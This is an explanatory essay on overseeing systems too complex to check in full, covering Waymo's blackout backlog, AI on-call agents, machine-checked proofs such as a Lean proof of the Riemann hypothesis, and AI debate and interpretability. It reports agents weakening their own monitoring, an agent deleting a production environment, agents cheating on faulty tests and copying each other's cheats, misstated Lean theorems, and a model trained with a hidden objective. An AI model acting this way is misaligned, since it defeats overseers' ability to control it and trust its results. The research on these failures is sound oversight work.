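On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars were already designed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from the company's staff first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

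A modest shortage of staff can quickly cause long waits. Suppose a team can answer ten requests a minute and normally gets four. If a power cut raises the number to 15, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next request will take ten minutes to reach the team. The team has plenty of spare capacity when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once, much as a few dips in voltage disconnected Virginia's data centres at the same time.

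Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and said afterwards that it was changing them to suit its current scale. This is a fairly clear example of the claim's third step, in which checking capacity does not keep pace with the system, though only on an unusual day. Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which reduces the staff's workload instead of adding staff. This reduces safety little if staff nearly always confirmed what the car already planned to do, but Waymo did not say how often they overruled it.

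The company could also stop the system. It paused the service, directed cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Even stopping safely took some planning, because a car that stops where it is may block a fire engine.

### AI agents on call

Companies that run software around the clock keep an engineer on call to respond to alarms. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should respond first and call a person only when they meet something truly new. Tane is building a product for this, so he has an interest in the answer, but he makes a good point about attention. Engineers set alarms to ignore small changes because waking somebody is disruptive. An agent could investigate every small change, including a slight slowdown that would otherwise lead to an outage a week later.

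Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He agrees that agents will fix many problems, but argues that by Ashby's law, a controller that handles more situations has to be more complex, which makes it harder for people to predict. Agents also need permission to act before they can repair anything. Tane expects them to call a person when they get stuck, whereas Hochstein fears that they will first try repairs that make things worse. Unlike the pilots of Air France 447, who took over an undamaged aircraft, the engineer would then inherit the effects of failed repairs as well as a problem that was already too hard for the agents. The agents may also still be making changes.

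This is a prediction, and several companies have reported good results so far. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes the tools that Google's engineers use. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent at Meta, and *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports on a system that runs part of Microsoft's cloud network.

| Company | What the AI does | Reported result |
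|---|---|---|
| Google | Suggests a likely cause | 10% less time to contain an incident |
| Google | Collects the relevant evidence on one screen | About 44% less time, for the incidents it supports |
| Meta | Investigates and advises | About 52% less time from detection to containment |
| Microsoft | Diagnoses and repairs network faults | Over 90% of well-understood faults resolved without people, in minutes instead of hours |

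Google's 10 percent is probably the most reliable figure, because it comes from A/B tests of work with and without the tool. Meta's comparison was observational, so the teams that used the agent may also have had easier incidents or more staff. Teams that had not written their own procedures for the agent saw an improvement of only 0 to 10 percent. The agent found the exact cause in 45 percent of scored cases. Microsoft's figure excludes unfamiliar faults, which still go to people.

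These figures don't settle the disagreement, because recovery can get faster on average while the worst incidents get longer. Suppose a company has 90 easy incidents a month that take an hour each and ten hard ones that take five hours each, for a total of 140 hours. Agents then fix the easy ones in five minutes, but their failed repairs double the length of the hard ones. The total falls to 107.5 hours, and the average incident is 23 percent shorter. The company is better off unless long outages do more damage per hour than short ones, but its engineers now handle only ten-hour emergencies. Companies could test Hochstein's prediction by publishing recovery times for their hardest incidents separately.

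AI agents that repair software handle some of the work created by agents that write it, which lets companies add still more software. An Anthropic engineer explains in *Claude on call* that the company's AI, Claude, investigates failures in the system that tests and releases Anthropic software. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and people review most of its fixes. Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and according to the article, agents are the only way to keep up. Google is preparing for a fourfold increase in changes.

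Rapid change can also make mistakes harder to undo. If dozens of changes follow a bad one, going back to the last good version might also remove an urgent security fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend switches that turn off individual features, so engineers don't have to undo all the later changes.

They also consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills, because manual repair can't keep up with the scale of the work, and would rather have engineers design the limits within which agents act. Bainbridge would probably object, since Google's agent still hands a problem to a person when it can't find the cause, and that person will need those skills. For now, Google lets the agent act alone only on minor incidents. Engineers can also press a "red button" that pauses every agent's actions. This should spare them the fight Hochstein imagines, if they notice in time that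 something is wrong. OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under.

### From failure to harm

A disputed outage at Amazon may be a small example of an agent making matters worse. In December 2025, an outage in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China hit a tool that helps customers track their spending. According to a press report summarised in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon denied that AI was to blame and said someone had misconfigured the access controls. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder described at least two small outages after engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervention.

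Both explanations could be true. An agent can make a bad decision, and loose access controls can let that decision do damage. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the two in a formula:

expected loss per decision = chance of a failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × average cost of the harm

Better models reduce the first term. The second depends on how much the system does without people, and organisations can reduce it by requiring approvals, detecting failures faster or adding a way to override the machine. In an invented example, a lender uses AI to decide on 1,000 loan applications a month. The AI fails in 3 percent of cases, and each harmful failure costs $50,000.

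| | Failures that lead to harm | Expected loss per decision | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no human review | 85% | 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 | $1,275,000 |
| Human review | 15% | 0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225 | $225,000 |

If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender comes out $950,000 ahead. The example assumes that reviewers catch 85 percent of failures, which looks optimistic given the experiments on automation bias. But with the example's other numbers unchanged, review would pay for itself even if they caught only about 22 percent.

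The formula also shows how losses grow when there are more applications than staff can review. Suppose the lender now handles 4,000 applications a month with an equally accurate AI, but its staff can still review only 1,000. The lender's expected loss is $225,000 on the reviewed applications, as before, and $3,825,000 on the other 3,000. The total is 18 times the earlier loss, on four times as many applications.

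These are illustrations, and Srivastava and Sah leave testing the formula on real incidents to others. Their attempt to apply it to Knight Capital is weak, because they infer a 98 percent chance of failure from a single failure. They also assume that the chance of failure doesn't depend on how much the organisation automates. But a company that trusts its automation might test it less, or might use it only after testing it more.

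### Agents that copy one another

An agent's chance of failing can also depend on what other agents have done. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores such dangers through imagined scenarios, including one in which agents follow one another when trading electricity. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured one such danger in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

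Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or tailor code to them. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem. Agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test. In some experiments, agents could also open a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The results below come from separate experiments with one OpenAI model.

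| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the cheats still spread. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised it cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Approval therefore affects copying, but so does the example itself, because no honest program could pass and the cheat gave agents a working example of one that did.

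Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the share that cheated to 12 percent. In smaller teams, though, a warning helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 percent still cheated.

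These agents imitated one another through a record that all of them could read. Each worked in its own copy of the task, and no agent's program depended on another's, so a diagram of which programs call which others would not show this link.

It is much less certain how common this is outside the laboratory. About 80 percent of the agents ran on the same model, and none of the problems could be solved honestly, which is unusual in ordinary work. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through an agent message board, but the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

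On-call agents share records too. Anthropic's agent reads a log of past incidents before each investigation and adds to it automatically, so a bad repair that seemed to work could become the starting point for the next investigation. Meta is stricter about what its agents learn from one another. A change to their shared procedures must do well in a replay of old incidents before the person responsible for the procedure can approve it. More than 100 rounds of updates produced about 30 proposals for new procedures, few enough for people to read, while the agents carry out several thousand investigations a month.

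## Checking results that nobody can read in full, 1976 to 2026

People can oversee something they don't understand if they have an easy and reliable way to check what it produces. A homeowner can try a new key in the lock without knowing how the locksmith cut it. If most complex systems worked like that, it would matter much less that they had become too complex for anyone to understand. Mathematics is a good test of this idea, because some proofs became too long to read decades before AI could write them.

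### Proofs that needed a computer

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A map with such an arrangement would need a fifth colour only if some smaller map did, so there can be no smallest map that needs five.

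A computer took more than 1,000 hours to check the arrangements, and many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could repeat by hand. But the best-known mistake found later was in the part people had worked out by hand, and Appel and Haken corrected it. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had completed a version in which the proof-checking program Coq confirmed every step.

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use for oranges. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees spent years on it, then reported that they were 99 percent certain that the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales responded by leading a team that rewrote the proof so that a program could check all of it, a project they finished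 in 2014.

A program that checks proofs can contain mistakes too, so its designers try to keep the part that must be correct small. Paulson (2026) reports in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the computer scientist Robin Milner designed a programming language in which only a protected core, the kernel, could create theorems. One program that Hales's team used has a kernel of only about 400 lines. Everything outside the kernel can be enormous, badly written or even designed to deceive, because it can only propose steps for the kernel to accept or reject.

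### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is now the best-known program of this kind. It appeared in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The example below proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, rfl⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, rfl⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by ring⟩
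```

The first two lines are the statement: if *a* is twice some number and *b* is twice some number, then *a* + *b* is twice some number. The other three lines are the proof, which gives *m* + *n* as the number required. Lean then handles it as follows:

1. It runs any tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps. Here `ring` does the algebra that turns 2*m* + 2*n* into 2(*m* + *n*).
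2. It expands the proof into a much longer one that spells out every step.
3. The kernel compares each step with a fixed list of logical rules, and rejects the proof if a single step breaks them.
4. On request, Lean lists the assumptions behind the theorem. This exposes any gap that the author filled with the placeholder `sorry`.
5. Anyone can export the full proof and run it through other checkers that different people have written.

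If `ring` has a bug and produces a false step, the kernel should reject it. So a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the last three lines, but not the first two, because the kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's last theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

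### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that no paper accompanied the proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

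The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, for four reasons. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

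The statement takes two lines, though it relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that definition more than a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored the statement to this proof.

Reading the whole proof at ten seconds a line would take about 47,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker verified it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. In Gan's coverage formula, this is very close to the case where machines can do all the checking, so the amount of new work hardly affects coverage.

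Torres describes a second attempt at the same problem that came out that day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, several people using AI models had reported problems in it. So mathematicians had more reason to trust the other proof, even though nobody could read it.

They still want to understand the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a 265-page guide within two days, with help from three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen smaller claims, proves none of them outright, and relies on the Lean code for some of the rest. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument as fourteen components. Both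 can help a specialist begin to understand the proof, but a mathematician could not yet teach from either.

### How the proof shrank

Volunteers first tried to trim the proof. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that automatically deleting everything the final theorem didn't use would have saved at most about 8 percent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument made up only 6.6 percent of the proof. Most of the rest built the tools it needed, including a good deal of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Within a few days the volunteers had cut the total by about a fifth.

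On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a complete rewrite, made with Claude, in two editions.

| Version | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 15 million | 17.5 million |
| Readable edition | About 300,000 | 478,000 |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 113,000 |

The compact edition is about 200 times shorter than the original in code and 155 times shorter overall. Dividing 17 million by 76,000 gives a factor of more than 220 because the first figure is all the lines of the original and the second is only the code in the compact edition. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while compiling the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary one.

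AI-written proofs seem to leave unusual room for shortening. A mathematician who needs the same argument ten times will usually prove it once, name it and refer back to it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates that authors achieve 73 percent of the possible shortening of this kind in Mathlib, 61 percent in other human research code and 31 percent in OpenAI's proofs. *Lean Census* (2026) similarly finds that AI-generated libraries have a larger share of their text in pieces used only once than human-written libraries do.

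Complexity is much easier to reverse when the rewritten version can still be checked exactly. Sernau's team could throw away almost everything because Lean would check at the end whether they still had a proof. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same theorems, and six kernels accepted it. Programmers who rewrite ordinary software have only their tests to rely on, which may partly explain why agents had such modest results when they tried to simplify it.

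The readable edition has since shrunk more slowly. By 27 November, contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but it was still about 480,000 lines long, according to figures that an AI agent compiled for Dehaye (*News from the front lines of AI disruption*, 2026). Dehaye, a mathematician, thinks a much shorter version will require a new idea.

OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no answers that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the answers. With *n* answers there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the hypothesis was that the work must grow exponentially with *n*, whatever the method. The website that hosts Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

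Within days, two researchers had posted simpler proofs. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they sensibly aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest method. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" in exploring approaches.

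These are two of the year's most famous results, so experts had good reason to work on them. Hundreds of less famous AI results may never be shortened.

### Checking the checker, and other software

In July 2026 Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually get to 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was produced with help from AI and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it as well. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda had a different bug, which also let the proof through. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

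People use two checkers because both are unlikely to fail on the same proof by chance. That reasoning is weaker if the author of the proof, human or AI, can search both programs for bugs and combine the ones they find. Paulson wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. But when OpenAI helped search Lean's kernel for more mistakes, nanoda caught all the ones found, which is some evidence for using a second checker. Breitner (2026) also writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs unless somebody asked it to.

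Breitner's remedy was con-leche, a checker that comes with its own proof. Claude wrote the program and, under his close supervision, proved that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. A bug could also remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a second language and proved that the translation follows the same method. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

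This is probably the best example so far of AI-written software that people can trust without reading it. Proving software correct has traditionally taken a great deal of work. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. The program had about 8,700 lines. The proof had about 200,000 and took some 20 person-years.

AI has made such proofs far cheaper, but even simple ones can take surprising effort. In one case from *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), the main difficulty was showing that a program gets the same pieces of text back after joining them with spaces and splitting the result at the spaces. OpenAI's Codex took about 193 steps and $8.67 to complete the proof. Another agent failed eight times on the same two obstacles.

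Making proofs easier to produce has also led to much bigger ones, as expected from the second step of the claim. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) mentions a collection of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He warns that independent checkers can't yet handle developments of that size. But it is much easier to raise capacity by adding computers and improving a checker than by training thousands of reviewers.

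### When nobody can state exactly what they want

With a proof checker, people can skip most of the reading, but they still have to read the statement, and statements are getting longer. Buzzard's post on Xena discusses an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. Just to understand what it claims, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, many from an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who said they had checked these definitions carefully. In this case, people can't fully oversee even the part the checker leaves to them.

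The statement can also be the wrong one. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Even when the statement is correct, Lean checks only the code, not the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one.

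Checking a statement is still far less work than checking a proof. Stefan Szeider read the Lean statement of OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found it correct, though its bound is weaker than the paper's. He also worked out, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the new method tries every combination on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The result is true but has no practical use, which a check in Lean could not reveal.

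Outside mathematics, people can often write exact requirements for part of a system but not for the whole.

| System | A requirement that a machine could check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's power grid | No generator disconnects while the voltage is within legal limits | Whether the grid would survive a disturbance that nobody foresaw |
| Knight Capital's trading | The account never holds more than $2 million in shares | Whether the trades make sense |
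| Amazon's address records | No program deletes the plan in use | Whether all the services can restart together |
| A welfare office | Every applicant gets a decision within 30 days | Whether the decisions are fair |

The first three requirements would each have exposed a fault that contributed to a real failure. Market circuit breakers similarly use an exact condition, such as a 7 percent fall, rather than an inexact one such as an "orderly market". Formal checking could therefore do much more for such systems than it does now.

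But somebody has to think of a requirement before it can be checked. In 2015 Chris Newcombe and colleagues at Amazon described testing the design of DynamoDB with a program that explores possible sequences of events. The program found a flaw that could lose data. The flaw took at least 35 steps to appear, and a human reviewer would very probably have missed it. In 2025 DynamoDB became unreachable because of a flaw in the separate software that managed its address. A proof also covers only a model of the world, so a proof about FirstEnergy's software would not have removed the trees.

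The welfare office is the hardest of the four cases because people disagree about what is fair. Officials can also treat an exact rule as a target and meet it without helping anyone, as in Christiano's example of the police force.

### Using AI to check AI

Even without an exact requirement, AI can help people find what deserves their attention. When readers found problems in Masullo's draft, an AI pointed to a passage, and a mathematician could then check whether the step really failed.

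Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a related idea in 2024 by asking judges questions about a story they were not allowed to read. Two AI models that had read it argued for opposite answers, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges got 88 percent right, compared with 60 percent without help. The experiment fits the oversight problem well because the judges never saw the whole text, but it depended on quotations that a simple program could verify. In later tests at Google DeepMind, with weaker AI models as judges, debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

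The method may also weaken as the gap in ability grows. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT modelled oversight as a game against a system 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage would expect to score about 91 percent. The researchers estimated that oversight would succeed in about 52 percent of debates, but only about 10 percent of cases where the stronger system had deliberately hidden a flaw in code.

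A different approach is to look inside the model, as Anthropic's interpretability team does. Jack Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team was giving less priority to explaining models completely, because that had proved difficult. He reported better progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic was already building monitors based on these tools, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

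Nothing like Lean's kernel exists to check these translations. If a tool reports that a model is trying to please its user, nobody has an exact statement of the model's thoughts to compare with the report. Researchers can instead plant a known property in a model and see whether others find it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.
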